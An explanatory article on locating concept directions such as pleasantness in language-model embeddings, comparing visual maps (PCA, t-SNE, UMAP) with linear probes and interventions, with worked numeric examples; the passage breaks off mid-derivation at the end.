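# Finding concept directions by eye in embedding maps, and how far to trust them against fitted probes

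## Embeddings, ratings and what a concept direction is

An embedding is the list of numbers a machine-learning model uses to represent an item such as a word, a sentence or an image. A language model computes its output from such lists, so researchers examine them to find out whether the model represents a human concept, such as the pleasantness of a sentence or the harm in a request. They can flatten the embeddings into a picture with one point per item, colour the points by people's ratings of the concept, and check whether the colour changes smoothly across the picture. They can also fit a probe, a simple formula that predicts the rating from the numbers. In both cases, they are looking for a direction in the space of embeddings along which the concept increases.

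The idea that concepts correspond to directions goes back at least to 2013, when researchers noticed that the step from "king" to "queen" in a model's embeddings was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". It is now called the linear representation hypothesis. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. The early evidence was weaker than its fame suggests. One well-known set of word embeddings solved 75% of analogies of the king-and-queen type on the original tests but fewer than 30% on a larger one.

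Some directions can be found without fitting them to ratings. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports on emotion representations in two open language models. The axis along which these representations varied most had correlations of 0.72 to 0.83 with human ratings of pleasantness at the best layers.

### Where an embedding comes from

*Embedding Projector* (Smilkov, Reif and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced Google's tool for viewing embeddings, treats each embedding as a point in space. Just as three numbers fix a point in a room, 1,000 numbers fix a point in a space of 1,000 dimensions, which is hard to imagine but still has distances and straight lines. The *full space* is this space with all its dimensions, before any flattening. A single dimension usually means nothing by itself, unlike a spreadsheet column that holds a person's age. If the embeddings capture a concept,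 it is more likely to be spread over many dimensions.

A language model splits a sentence into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has its own list of numbers, called its activations. Mistral-7B has 32 layers, so a sentence of twelve tokens yields 384 lists. Getting a single embedding for the sentence means choosing one of these lists or combining them.

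Averaging activations over the tokens is common. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, averaged separately at every layer, while Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, did so only at the middle layer. Others use a single token. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, took the activations at the adjective in made-up film reviews. Some models are built specifically to embed whole texts. González-Márquez and Kobak (2024), in *Learning representations of learning representations*, compared several, with embeddings of 768 to 3,072 numbers. Some of these models average over all tokens, and others use a special token that stands for the whole text.

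The choice of token and layer affects what an analysis can find. Tigges and colleagues found sentiment at commas, full stops and names as well as at emotional words, so an analysis confined to adjectives would miss part of it. In most of the experiments in the survey by Lee and colleagues, linear structure was clearest in the middle layers. There is no settled explanation for this, and the mathematical arguments for expecting linear structure apply to the last layer.

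### The running example

Suppose we have 200 English sentences. Each has an embedding of 1,000 numbers, which we get by averaging a language model's middle-layer activations over the sentence's tokens. A panel of readers has also judged how pleasant each sentence is, from 1 (very unpleasant) to 7 (very pleasant), and the panel's average is the sentence's *rating*. "The milk had gone sour" might get 2.1 and "Her brother came home safe" 6.4. Data of this kind typically form a table, here with 200 rows and 1,000 columns, plus one column of ratings that comes from outside the model.

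The exact quality the panel rates matters more than it seems to. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers used linear probes to read the board state from a model trained on records of Othello moves. The probes reached only 62–75% accuracy when the stones were labelled black or white, but 99% when the researchers relabelled them "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player to move. Likewise, rating the 200 sentences as "pleasant to read" could give quite different results from rating them as "pleasant for the person described".

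### Scores, directions and R²

A *concept direction* is a straight line in the full space along which a concept increases, so that an item's position on the line predicts its rating. In symbols it is a list of weights w, one for each dimension. The score of a sentence with embedding x is

w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀.

If w has length 1, the score is the place on the line where a perpendicular dropped from the sentence's point would land.

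Two dimensions are enough to show the arithmetic. Let w = (0.6, 0.8), and take five sentences:

| Sentence | Embedding x | Score w·x | Rating | Rating predicted from the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−4, 3) | 0 | 2 | 1.6 |
| B | (3, −1) | 1 | 3 | 2.8 |
| C | (−2, 4) | 2 | 3 | 4.0 |
| D | (5, 0) | 3 | 5 | 5.2 |
| E | (4, 2) | 4 | 7 | 6.4 |

For instance, sentence E scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4. The last column comes from the best-fitting straight line through the scores and ratings, 1.6 + 1.2 × score.

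*R²* is the share of the variation in the ratings that the predictions account for. The five ratings average 4, and their squared distances from that average add up to 16. The squared errors of the predictions add up to 1.6, so R² is 1 − 1.6/16 = 0.90. A value of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean doing no better than guessing the average every time. The embedding's first number alone gives an R² of 0.57 and its second alone gives 0.03, so the two together predict the ratings much better than either does alone.

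In 1,000 dimensions, w has far more weights than there are ratings if only 200 sentences are rated, so some w will almost always reproduce the ratings exactly, even if they are random. R² is therefore evidence of a concept direction only when it is computed on sentences that were not used to choose w.

Grand, Blank and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic projection*, chose w without using any ratings. For size, they drew lines from each of "small", "little" and "tiny" to each of "large", "big" and "huge" in a 300-dimensional space of word embeddings, averaged the nine lines, and scored animals and other things by their position along the average. They did the same for danger, pleasantness and other features, and compared the scores with the judgements of about 25 people per list. They report that the scores recovered human judgements across a range of categories and features. The method is still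 crude, since a single line for a feature was typically about 57 degrees from the average of the other eight, which is why they averaged the lines instead of relying on one pair of words.

### Map, gradient, probe, intervention

A *map* is a two- or three-dimensional picture of the embeddings, with one point per item. The usual methods are principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the points spread out most, and t-SNE and UMAP, which are designed to keep near neighbours close together.

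A *gradient* is a smooth change of colour across a map whose points carry a rating as their colour. (It has nothing to do with the gradients that engineers use to train a model.)

A *probe* is a simple model fitted to predict a rating or label from the full embedding. Here it is usually linear, so its weights are a candidate for w.

An *intervention* changes a running model's activations along a direction to see whether the output changes as expected for that concept. Tigges and colleagues gave a language model the opening of an enthusiastic film review and pushed the model's activations towards the negative end of their sentiment direction. The further they pushed, the more negative the continuations became.

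### Three different claims

With these terms in place, it is possible to separate three statements that people often run together:

1. The rating changes smoothly across the map.
2. A straight line in the full space predicts the rating.
3. The model uses that direction to compute its output.

A map can show an obvious gradient in a rating that no single direction predicts. Suppose the 200 embeddings lie in a flat, evenly filled disc, with the most pleasant sentences at the centre and steadily less pleasant ones towards the rim on every side. The rating rises and then falls along any straight line across the disc, and the best linear prediction has an R² near 0. Real models also contain curved arrangements, though not this exact one. Lee and colleagues list days of the week on a circle, numbers on a spiral, and, in one older type of network, word position in concentric shells.

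A concept can have a straight-line direction in the embedding even when the map shows no colour gradient for it. Suppose the sentences differ enormously in length and topic but only a little in pleasantness. A PCA map will spread them by length and topic. If pleasantness runs perpendicular to both, the map leaves it out and the colours look randomly mixed, but a probe that uses all 1,000 numbers can still predict the ratings well. An interactive essay, *Seeing Through the Projection* (2024), shows the same effect with 50 points that form two clusters in three dimensions. The clusters look separate from one angle but overlap completely when the view makes a quarter turn.

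A linear probe can recover a value that the model does not use to produce its output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a small example. A network receives three whole numbers and has three internal units. The first unit holds the sum of the first two numbers, the second holds the sum of all three, and the third copies the third number. The output depends only on the second unit. For the input 3, 4, 2, the units hold 7, 9 and 2, and the output is 9. A probe on the first unit recovers the sum of the first two numbers perfectly for every input, but overwriting that unit with any other value would not change the output.

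The same thing happens in networks that were not built to demonstrate it. The paper also studied BERT, a language model trained here to judge the logical relation between two sentences. Probes could recover the relation between two noun phrases at nearly every location tested, but swapping in activations from a different input changed the answer as that relation would predict at only a few of those locations. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a starker case, in which a probe on a model's final layer recovered the right answer on 73.9% of the trials the model got wrong, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

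This is why *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats a successful probe as evidence that information is present, but leaves open whether the model depends on it. Elazar and colleagues tested for this dependence in 2021 by deleting the information, a method they called "amnesic probing". According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), they found that a property's probe accuracy need not match its importance to the task.

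A model may also use information that a probe recovers poorly. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found middle-layer activations from which probes recovered little about the count, even though replacing those activations flipped the model's answer.

Some directions pass the test. Tigges and colleagues paired positive film reviews with negative ones and swapped only the sentiment component of their activations. With their best direction, the swap flipped the model's classification in 53.5% of cases, against 0.6% for a random direction. The random direction is an important control because a large enough push in any direction might disturb the output. Berg and Kaiser included the same kind of control when they steered models along a pleasantness direction.

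### Why look at maps at all

The main argument for starting with a map is that it needs no hypothesis about shape. A linear probe can only measure how well a straight line works, whereas a map can reveal a curve, a few separate clumps, or a batch of duplicated sentences that nobody thought to check for. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) quotes the statistician John Tukey, who called the eye "the best finder we have of the wholly unanticipated". It also warns that a misleading picture is hard to unsee, and says that any hypothesis that comes from a map should be tested separately.

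Choi and Weber drew one point per emotion for two language models, placing emotions further apart the more easily a classifier could distinguish them. The points formed a rough V, with neutral at the bottom and pleasant and unpleasant emotions along the two arms. An accuracy figure for pleasantness alone would not have suggested this shape. Psychologists find a similar V when people rate emotions for pleasantness and intensity. The match with human ratings was better than shuffled labels would explain at 36 of the 42 layers in one model and 17 of the 32 in the other.

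A single map can also be reused with any number of colourings. González-Márquez and Kobak made one t-SNE map of about 24,000 abstracts submitted to a machine-learning conference and coloured it in turn by topic, year, reviewers' scores and the authors' inferred gender. Topic and year produced clear patterns. Scores did not, which González-Márquez and Kobak took as a sign that the conference's decisions did not favour particular topics. That is a reasonable reading, since the map arranges papers largely by topic. But the colouring cannot show whether any straight line through the 768-dimensional space behind the map predicts the scores.

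## Drawing the map: projection, number of dimensions and colour

Anyone looking for a gradient first has to choose how to project the embeddings, how many dimensions to keep and which colours represent which ratings. The projection method matters most, because a direction in the picture corresponds to a direction in the full space with PCA but not with t-SNE or UMAP.

### PCA

PCA subtracts the average embedding from every embedding to centre the points on zero, then finds the direction along which they vary most, the first principal component. Each later component is the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The components are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, a table of how each pair of dimensions varies together. A sentence's score on each component is the same sum w·x as before, and a two-dimensional map plots the first score against the second.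 According to de Bodt and colleagues, no other linear projection onto two dimensions keeps more of the variance. The earliest such map they found, from 1960, shows the shell measurements of 48 turtles.

The five sentences A to E from the previous section have an average embedding of (1.2, 1.6). After we subtract it, PCA gives a first component of roughly (0.92, −0.40), which carries 92% of the variance, and a second of (0.40, 0.92), which carries the other 8%. A plot of the first component alone would keep most of the variance, but that component predicts the ratings with an R² of only 0.46. The second component predicts them about as well, with an R² of 0.45. PCA does not use the ratings, so a component's share of the variance is no guide to how much of the concept it captures.

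Each PCA map coordinate is a weighted sum of the embedding's numbers, so equal steps along a straight line in the full space become equal, usually shorter, steps along a straight line in the map. A step of length 1 along a concept direction w has length cos θ on the map, where θ is the angle between w and the plane of the map. The step is half its true length at 60 degrees and vanishes at 90 degrees, as when pleasantness was perpendicular to length and topic.

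Each arrow on the map also corresponds to a direction in the full space. For example, an arrow pointing 30 degrees above the horizontal represents 0.87 × (first component) + 0.50 × (second component), which is a list of 1,000 weights like any other w. A sentence's position along the arrow is its score on that direction. If pleasantness rises steadily along the arrow, the full-space direction predicts the 200 ratings exactly as well as the arrow does. This doesn't show whether it would predict the ratings of new sentences.

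Each axis of a PCA map is a direction in the full embedding space, although it need not match anything a person could name. The signs of the axes are arbitrary, so one program may draw the mirror image of another's map. Projection never lengthens the distance between two points, so if both axes have the same scale, two sentences far apart on the map are at least that far apart in the full space. Projection can shorten distances, however, so sentences close together on the map may be far apart in the full space.

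### t-SNE

t-SNE starts from neighbours. For each sentence i, it converts the distances d to all the other sentences into probabilities:

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) ÷ (the sum of the same expression over all sentences other than i).

Suppose a sentence has just three others around it, at distances 1, 2 and 3, and σ is 1. The probabilities are 0.81, 0.18 and 0.01. If we move the farthest sentence to distance 6, they become 0.82, 0.18 and 0.00. The probabilities hardly change, so they contain almost no information about how far away a distant sentence is.

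The program adjusts the width σ separately for each sentence until the effective number of neighbours reaches a value that the user sets, the *perplexity*. (Perplexity is 2 raised to the entropy, in bits, of the probabilities. It is about 1.7 in the example with distances 1, 2 and 3.) σ is therefore narrower for sentences in crowded regions than for isolated ones. The program then averages p(j|i) and p(i|j) to give each pair of sentences a single value, and rescales these values to add up to 1 over the whole dataset.

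Next, t-SNE places one point per sentence on the page and computes a second set of probabilities from the distances there, this time proportional to 1/(1 + distance²). It moves the points in many small steps to make the two sets match, minimising the sum of p × log(p/q) over all pairs, where p comes from the full space and q from the page. A pair with a large p and a small q adds a lot to this sum, so separating true neighbours increases it much more than putting two unrelated sentences side by side.

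### UMAP

UMAP first builds a graph that links each sentence to its k nearest neighbours in the full space, with k = 15 by default in the standard software. The link to the nearest neighbour gets weight 1, and the weights of the others fall off exponentially with their extra distance, at a rate chosen separately for each sentence. A link can therefore have different weights a and b when calculated from each of its two sentences, and UMAP combines these into a + b − ab. For instance, weights of 0.5 and 0.4 become 0.7.

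It then lays the graph out on the page. Linked points attract each other in proportion to the weight of their link, randomly chosen pairs repel each other, and the layout settles over a few hundred rounds. Another setting, the minimum distance, controls how tightly linked points can pack together.

### What a gradient in a neighbour map shows

Unlike PCA, neither method produces a formula that takes an embedding to a position on the page. Both place the points directly and score the layout only by the distances between them. Rotating or mirroring the finished map doesn't change the fit, so "horizontal" and "vertical" have no meaning. Sentences that lie along a straight line in the full space may appear on the map as a curve or in several pieces. Distances between separate groups are a poor guide to how different the groups are, for the reason given in the small example.

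If pleasantness changes smoothly across a t-SNE or UMAP map, sentences near each other in the full space tend to have similar ratings. Ratings unrelated to position in that space would normally give a speckled map. But a smooth map is not evidence of a concept direction, because the disc described earlier has no such direction and would probably give a smooth t-SNE map too.

t-SNE and UMAP may not be the natural choice for finding gradients. In their table of typical uses, de Bodt and colleagues list both for visualising clusters. For continuous structures they list other methods, including PHATE and Isomap, which tries to preserve distances measured along the data's surface. For global structure they list metric multidimensional scaling, which arranges points so that distances on the page match distances in the full space as closely as possible. The simplest related method, classical scaling,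 gives the same picture as PCA when the distances are straight-line distances.

### Settings that change the picture

*Perplexity and neighbour count* set how much of the data counts as a sentence's neighbourhood. A common t-SNE default is a perplexity of 30, which is a tiny fraction of 24,000 abstracts but 15% of our 200 sentences. Lower values emphasise small groups and tend to break the map into fragments, while higher values give more weight to the broad arrangement. A pleasantness gradient that appears at a perplexity of 30 but not at 15 or 50 is weak evidence.

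*Initialisation* is where the points start. Far-apart groups have little effect on each other's final positions, so the large-scale layout of a t-SNE map can depend heavily on the start. Two runs on the same embeddings from random starting positions may put the same group at opposite edges. Starting from a PCA map makes the result repeatable and keeps some of PCA's broad arrangement. A gradient across the whole t-SNE map may then be partly left over from PCA, in which case it is better to examine it in the PCA map.

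PCA includes *centring*, which subtracts the average embedding from every embedding, but some programs that compute a similar decomposition omit this step. Language-model activations often share a large offset, and without centring the first component mostly points from zero towards the average embedding. Centring doesn't affect t-SNE or UMAP if they use straight-line distances, because it shifts every point by the same amount. It can make a large difference if they use the angles between embeddings.

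*Rescaling* means dividing each dimension by its standard deviation so that all of them vary equally. It stops a few dimensions with very large values from dominating the map, but it also inflates dimensions that barely vary. For the five sentences, rescaling lowered the first component's R² for predicting the ratings from 0.46 to 0.25 and raised the second's from 0.45 to 0.66. Together the two components give 0.91 either way, but a plot of the first alone would show a much fainter trend after rescaling.

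Analysts often also use PCA to cut the embeddings to between 10 and 100 dimensions before running t-SNE or UMAP. This saves computation and removes noise, but it can also remove a concept that varies little across the sentences.

Papers often omit the details needed to judge these choices. Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, reviewed 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business. Most named the software, but papers did not say whether they had set optional parameters such as perplexity, mainly because they had used the defaults. Cashman and colleagues point out that these omissions allow researchers to choose the setting whose map best fits their hypothesis.

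### Two dimensions, three or more

Studies of what people can see in PCA maps and similar plots suggest that adding a third dimension does not always help, even though a PCA map then always keeps at least as much variance. In *Empirical Guidance on Scatterplot and Dimension Reduction Technique Choices*, Sedlmair, Munzner and Tory (2013) reduced 75 datasets with four methods, including PCA and t-SNE, and drew each result as a flat scatterplot, a rotatable 3D scatterplot and a grid of flat plots showing every pair of dimensions. Two trained coders each spent about 80 hours on the 816 displays, scoring from 1 to 5 how clearly each coloured group stood apart.

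The flat plot was often good enough. When it was not, the most promising remedy was another 2D plot made with a different reduction method. The grid of pairs occasionally helped. Interactive 3D rarely helped and often made the groups harder to separate, even on artificial datasets that Sedlmair and colleagues had built as the best case for it. They attribute part of the difficulty to plotting disconnected points, which lack the shadows and shading people use to judge depth and which hide other points behind them.

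They also review earlier user studies, most of which agree. In one, people searched a map of documents at least as well in two dimensions as in three, even when the 2D map carried only 50–70% of the variance that the 3D map did. A later browsing study was less conclusive. A study of unreduced data found some benefit from 3D when a question involved three variables at once, but its dataset had only six points.

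It is unclear how far this applies to gradients, because the coders judged separate groups rather than smooth changes of colour, and half the datasets had seven dimensions or fewer before reduction. One of the two coders was also the study's first author. Their scores agreed closely (0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement), but one tended to prefer the 3D plots and the other the flat ones. An analyst's feeling that rotation makes a pattern clearer is therefore weak evidence by itself. For 200 sentences, a grid of flat PCA maps is a sensible alternative. The first five components give ten pairs, and if pleasantness follows the fourth component, the change of colour should be visible in every panel that includes that component.

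A rotating 3D PCA map is a limited version of a *tour*, an animation that moves smoothly through many flat projections of the same data. Every frame is a linear projection, so any arrow drawn on it represents a direction in the full space. In 1,000 dimensions there are far too many views to cover, so people usually run tours on the first few principal components. The frames of a rotating 3D t-SNE map are views of an arrangement that t-SNE has already made, and no arrow drawn on them represents a direction in the full space.

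Interactive tools make all of this easy to try. Google's Embedding Projector runs in a web browser, offers PCA, t-SNE and UMAP, and colours the points by any column of the data. Clicking a point lists its nearest neighbours in the original space, so users can quickly check whether two points that touch on the map are also close there. Users can also build their own axis from two groups of items, much as Grand and colleagues did with "small" and "large". However, someone who rotates the cloud until the colours line up has used the ratings to choose the view, so the resulting gradient needs a stricter test than one in a view fixed beforehand.

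### Colour scales

A *sequential* scale runs from light to dark, in one hue or several. Viridis, a common default, goes from dark purple through green to yellow. A *diverging* scale has two strong colours at the ends and a pale one in the middle. A *rainbow* scale runs through the spectrum.

Pleasantness rated from 1 to 7 has a natural midpoint at 4, so a diverging colour scale makes sense, but only if its pale colour sits at 4. If the 200 ratings average 4.8 and the software centres the scale on that average, a mildly pleasant sentence rated 4.5 will appear in the colour for unpleasant. Even with the right midpoint, a diverging scale draws attention to the crossing at 4 and can make an even spread of ratings look like two separate groups. If most sentences score between 3.8 and 4.3 and the software stretches the whole colour scale over that range, trivial differences will look large.

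The University of Washington lecture slides *CSE442 Color* list the usual objections to rainbow scales: hues have no natural order, colour-blind readers struggle with them, some of the colours show fine detail badly, and people divide the spectrum into named colours, so they see bands where the data change evenly. On our map, sentences rated 4.4 and 4.6 might fall on opposite sides of the change from green to yellow and appear to belong to different groups.

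Rainbow colour scales have done better in experiments than their reputation suggests. In *Rainbows Revisited*, Reda and Szafir (2020) showed 180 people sets of four coloured images and asked them to find the odd one out. Three images were random samples from one underlying pattern, and the fourth came from a slightly different pattern. Guessing would give 25%, but people were right 69.1% of the time with rainbow scales, 67.4% with sequential scales of several hues, 66.2% with diverging scales and 63.3% with single-hue scales. People did better with scales that passed through more distinct colour names. A second experiment found no evidence that vivid bands make people see differences that are not there.

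*Rainbow Colormaps* reports three further experiments that suggest a trade-off. Colourful scales made people more likely to notice features of the overall distribution, while plainer ones made them more likely to report small local variations. Ware, Stone and Szafir (2023) review the debate in *Rainbow Colormaps Are Not All Bad*. They accept that rainbows suit some tasks and argue that the field has turned reasonable caution into dogma.

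Scales like viridis look like the safer choice for finding a gradient, since scales of several hues came within two percentage points of the rainbows while still running steadily from dark to light. A gradient is a large-scale feature, for which these results seem to favour a rainbow, but Reda and Szafir used continuous images, whereas an embedding map is a scatter of dots. They also tested whether people could tell two patterns apart, which is a different task from judging whether one pattern changes smoothly or in steps, where a rainbow's bands would do most harm. Redrawing the map with a second scale takes seconds, and a boundary that moves when the colours change is an effect of the colour scale.

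### Colours that hide disagreement

The usual colouring shows only the panel's average rating, which hides how much the readers disagreed. A sentence that everyone rated 4 gets the same colour as one that half the panel rated 1 and the other half rated 7. Mason, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Colour Blinded by the Noise*, tested whether different ways of colouring uncertain values stop people from seeing patterns that the values are too uncertain to support. They showed 137 people plates modelled on colour-blindness tests, each with about 1,000 coloured circles, some of which formed a digit. They varied how much the digit differed from its background and how uncertain each circle's value was.

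When each circle showed only its average, people read the digit equally well however uncertain the values were. Also making uncertain circles less saturated had no detectable effect on this. Colouring each circle with a sample of its possible values, either as a mosaic of small pixels or blended into one colour, made the digit fade as the uncertainty grew. The fading roughly matched standard statistical tests, although the digit was still too visible when uncertainty was high.

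This suggests redrawing the map of the 200 sentences a few times, colouring each point by the rating of one randomly chosen reader instead of the panel's average. If the gradient is still visible, it does not depend on averaging away the readers' disagreement. This suggestion is an extrapolation, because the study's participants were reading digits in tightly packed circles. Mason and colleagues also noticed, but did not test, that the palette affected how visible the digits were and that they were easier to see in smaller plots. A thumbnail of a map may therefore look more convincing than the same map at full size.

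### Points that cover other points

Most plotting software draws points in the order of the data file, with later points on top. If the file is sorted from least to most pleasant, the most pleasant sentences cover the others wherever points overlap, and a region with equal numbers of pleasant and unpleasant sentences will look pleasant. The effect is usually small with 200 points, but with 24,000, differences in density alone can create a gradient, because crowded regions show mostly their highest ratings while sparse regions show all of theirs.

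Drawing the points in random order removes the bias, and smaller dots reduce the overlap. Transparency shows where points are dense, but it mixes their colours. Yellow over purple gives a shade that may not be on the scale or, worse, may match the colour of a middling rating. Mason and colleagues had this problem with their blended circles, whose colours matched the legend less closely as uncertainty rose. For large datasets it is often clearer to divide the map into small cells and colour each by its average rating, leaving out cells with only a few points.

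### What researchers use maps for

Cashman and colleagues found that PCA was by far the most common method in the 71 papers they surveyed. Sixty-three of the papers included a 2D scatterplot and only nine included a 3D one. In 41% of the papers, the authors marked the points by another variable, usually with colour or symbols, and compared it with the layout. This is the same as colouring sentences by pleasantness, although the variable in these papers was often a category. The survey left out computer science, so it does not describe how machine-learning researchers treat embeddings.

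Some papers used maps to explore their data, but more used them to confirm an existing hypothesis. In a typical case, researchers measured honey samples with an electronic tongue, plotted the measurements with PCA, and took the visible separation of the samples as confirmation that the device could identify the flower each honey came from. Other papers did both. One team first checked that a t-SNE map of lung cells separated diseased tissue from healthy tissue, then recoloured the map by two proteins to see where they were concentrated.

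Cashman and colleagues object to using maps to confirm findings because projecting the data into fewer dimensions discards information. To test whether the measurements can distinguish two groups, they suggest training a classifier on all the dimensions, which amounts to fitting a probe.

They also found many maps that were easy to misread. Some papers put gridlines and titles such as "UMAP1" on axes that have no meaning, and researchers often interpreted the distances between groups in maps that do not preserve them. *Distances, Neighborhoods, or Dimensions?*, an article on "projection literacy", attributes such mistakes to a lack of knowledge about how linear and non-linear methods differ. Cashman and colleagues note that scientists want to draw conclusions from directions and distances. PCA may be popular partly because a linear map justifies at least some of these conclusions.

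### Which gradient supports which claim

The table applies only if the colours represent the data fairly and the pattern is too strong to be due to chance. It doesn't cover whether the model uses a direction, which only an intervention can test.

| Map | What is visible | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA, or one frame of a tour | Steady change along a straight arrow | A direction in the full space predicts these ratings, at least as well as the arrow does | Whether it predicts new ratings, and whether a confound explains it |
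| PCA, or one frame of a tour | Rings, or a curved band of colour | The rating varies with position in this plane | Whether any straight line predicts it |
| t-SNE or UMAP | Smooth change of colour | Items close together in the full space tend to have similar ratings | Whether a concept direction exists |
| t-SNE or UMAP | Separate groups in different colours | Average ratings differ between the groups | Whether the order and spacing of the groups mean anything |
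| Any of these | No visible pattern | This view does not display the rating clearly | Whether the full space predicts it |

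## Turning a visible gradient into a measured direction

An observation such as "the colour seems to change towards the upper right" is hard to check or to compare across maps. A linear regression of the ratings on the map's coordinates replaces it with an arrow and a number. For a two-dimensional map the formula is

rating ≈ b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂,

where z₁ and z₂ are a sentence's horizontal and vertical positions. The regression chooses b₀, b₁ and b₂ to make the squared errors as small as possible, which amounts to laying a tilted plane over the map. The arrow (b₁, b₂) points the way the plane rises fastest.

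Suppose the 200 sentences have an average rating of 4.2 and the regression on their PCA map gives b₁ = 0.6 and b₂ = 0.3. The arrow points about 27 degrees above the horizontal. A sentence at position (2, 1) has a predicted rating of 4.2 + 1.2 + 0.3 = 5.7. The predicted rating rises by 0.67 for each unit of distance along the arrow and does not change as you move at right angles to it.

*Map R²* is the share of the rating's variance that this regression predicts. The two coordinates of a PCA map are uncorrelated, so map R² is the sum of the rating's squared correlations with each. For example, correlations of 0.5 and 0.3 give 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34.

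The fitted arrow can differ a lot from one drawn by eye. For the five sentences A to E, regression on the two PCA coordinates gives the arrow (0.32, 1.06), which rises at 73 degrees, even though the first component carries 92% of the variance. Someone working by eye might instead draw an arrow from the average position of the three less pleasant sentences to that of the two more pleasant ones. That arrow rises at only 13 degrees, and positions along it predict the ratings with an R² of 0.52, against 0.91 for the regression arrow. The arrow between the averages tilts towards the direction in which the points are most spread out, and regression corrects for this.

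### Property fitting

Psychologists call this technique *property fitting*. They developed it for multidimensional scaling (MDS), which turns judgements of how much things differ into a map. TIBCO's *Multidimensional Scaling Introductory Overview* refers readers to a 1978 book by Kruskal and Wish for the regression method. *smacof Version 2*, an article on MDS software, names Rabinowitz (1975) as one of the first to suggest drawing outside variables as axes on such maps.

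The axes of an MDS map have no fixed orientation, so the horizontal axis has no meaning of its own. Property fitting avoids this problem because rotating the map also rotates the fitted arrow and leaves map R² unchanged.

The map should also be made before the ratings are used. Carroll and Arabie (1980), in *Multidimensional Scaling*, call models "external" when one set of points is fixed in advance. Other methods use the ratings to help place the points. *smacof Version 2* gives an example with 13 facial expressions, in which the software forced the map's two axes to follow ratings of pleasantness and tension. The map then fitted people's judgements of difference less well (a misfit score of 0.183 instead of 0.106), but the ratings could be read off the axes exactly. A perfect gradient on such a map is not evidence about the data, because the method put it there.

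A teaching handout, the University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Interpreting MDScaling Solutions Using Regression and Clustering*, contains an example small enough to check by hand. It uses a three-dimensional MDS map of 17 materials, including felt, brick and sandpaper, which people also rated from 0 to 100 on several scales. Written in points on the 100-point scale, the regression for the scale called "smooth" is

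rating ≈ 44.1 − 16.3z₁ + 12.3z₂ + 4.8z₃.

The handout prints the coordinates and average ratings of five of the materials. The last column applies the formula to them:

| Material | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | Average rating | Predicted rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | −0.42 | 0.61 | −1.12 | 54 | 53 |
| Second | −1.13 | 1.24 | −0.62 | 72 | 75 |
| Third | 1.42 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 30 | 31 |
| Fourth | 0.72 | 0.44 | 1.54 | 52 | 45 |
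| Last | 0.85 | −0.46 | −1.47 | 14 | 18 |

R² over all 17 materials is 0.905 for this scale and 0.784 for the "hard" scale. Both are high, but fitting three coordinates to random ratings of 17 items would give an R² of about 0.19. With two coordinates and 200 items, it would be about 0.01.

The example also shows how an arrow can end up at the wrong angle. The handout draws the "smooth" arrow from the standardised coefficients −0.72 and 0.22, which put it 17 degrees above the horizontal on the first two dimensions. The coefficients in the formula, which reproduce the ratings, put it at 37 degrees. The 0.22 is probably a misprint, since the rest of the output implies about 0.52. Even without misprints, standardised coefficients give the wrong angle if the points spread further along one axis than another. Unstandardised coefficients are safer for drawing because they give the change in rating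 per unit of distance on the map.

### How much an arrow explains

The facial expression data are an early precedent for colouring a map by pleasantness. According to R Documentation's *Facial Expression Data*, the judgements of difference come from a 1962 study by Abelson and Sermat, and the pleasantness ratings from a separate study in 1958. The expressions include "savoring a Coke" and "grief at death of mother". In *smacof Version 2*, regressing pleasantness on the two map coordinates gives coefficients of −3.87 and −1.50. Standardising the ratings first gives −1.62 and −0.63, a shorter arrow in the same direction. The article doesn't report R² for this fit, which would show how closely the pleasantness ratings follow that direction.

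The article's second example shows why R² is needed. It maps 60 mental states, such as awe, worry and sleepiness, by how much their associated brain activity differs, then fits arrows for eight ratings. R² ranges from 0.441 for "emotion" to 0.085 for "mind". The plot shows all eight arrows, even though those for "mind" and "low arousal" each explain less than 10% of the variance.

Ecologists do the same thing with maps of field sites arranged by the species found there, but they fit measurements such as soil chemistry instead of pleasantness. An example in the documentation from vegandevs, who maintain a widely used ecology package, fits 14 soil variables to one such map. Aluminium has an R² of 0.53 and molybdenum 0.06. The package multiplies each arrow's length by the square root of R², so aluminium's arrow is about three times as long as molybdenum's. Weaker relationships therefore get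 shorter arrows, but lengths are comparable only within a single plot, because the software also stretches all the arrows to fill the available space.

### When the pattern is curved

An arrow can describe only a steady change in one direction. vegandevs warn that the relationship between a map and an outside variable may not be that simple, and suggest fitting a smooth surface instead. The function described in R Documentation's *ordisurf* replaces the tilted plane with such a surface, uses the data to set how much it can bend, and draws the result as contour lines, like those on a hiking map.

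If the contours are straight, parallel and evenly spaced, the surface is a plane and the arrow has captured the pattern. The arrow misses at least part of the pattern if the contours bend or close into rings. In the disc described earlier, with the most pleasant sentences at the centre, the contours would form circles and the arrow would have a map R² near 0. An optional setting lets the function flatten the surface completely when the data do not support any pattern, and it then draws no contours.

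A simpler check is to add z₁², z₂² and z₁z₂ to the regression. If pleasantness falls with the square of the distance from the disc's centre, R² rises from about 0 to 1. Extra terms always raise R² a little on the sentences used to fit them, so the comparison should use sentences left out of the fit.

### Carrying the arrow back to the full space

Since an arrow on a PCA map corresponds to a direction in the full space, we can work out that direction's weights from the regression. The first coordinate is z₁ = v₁·(x − m), where v₁ is the list of 1,000 weights that defines the first component and m is the average embedding. The second coordinate is the same with v₂. Substituting both into the regression gives

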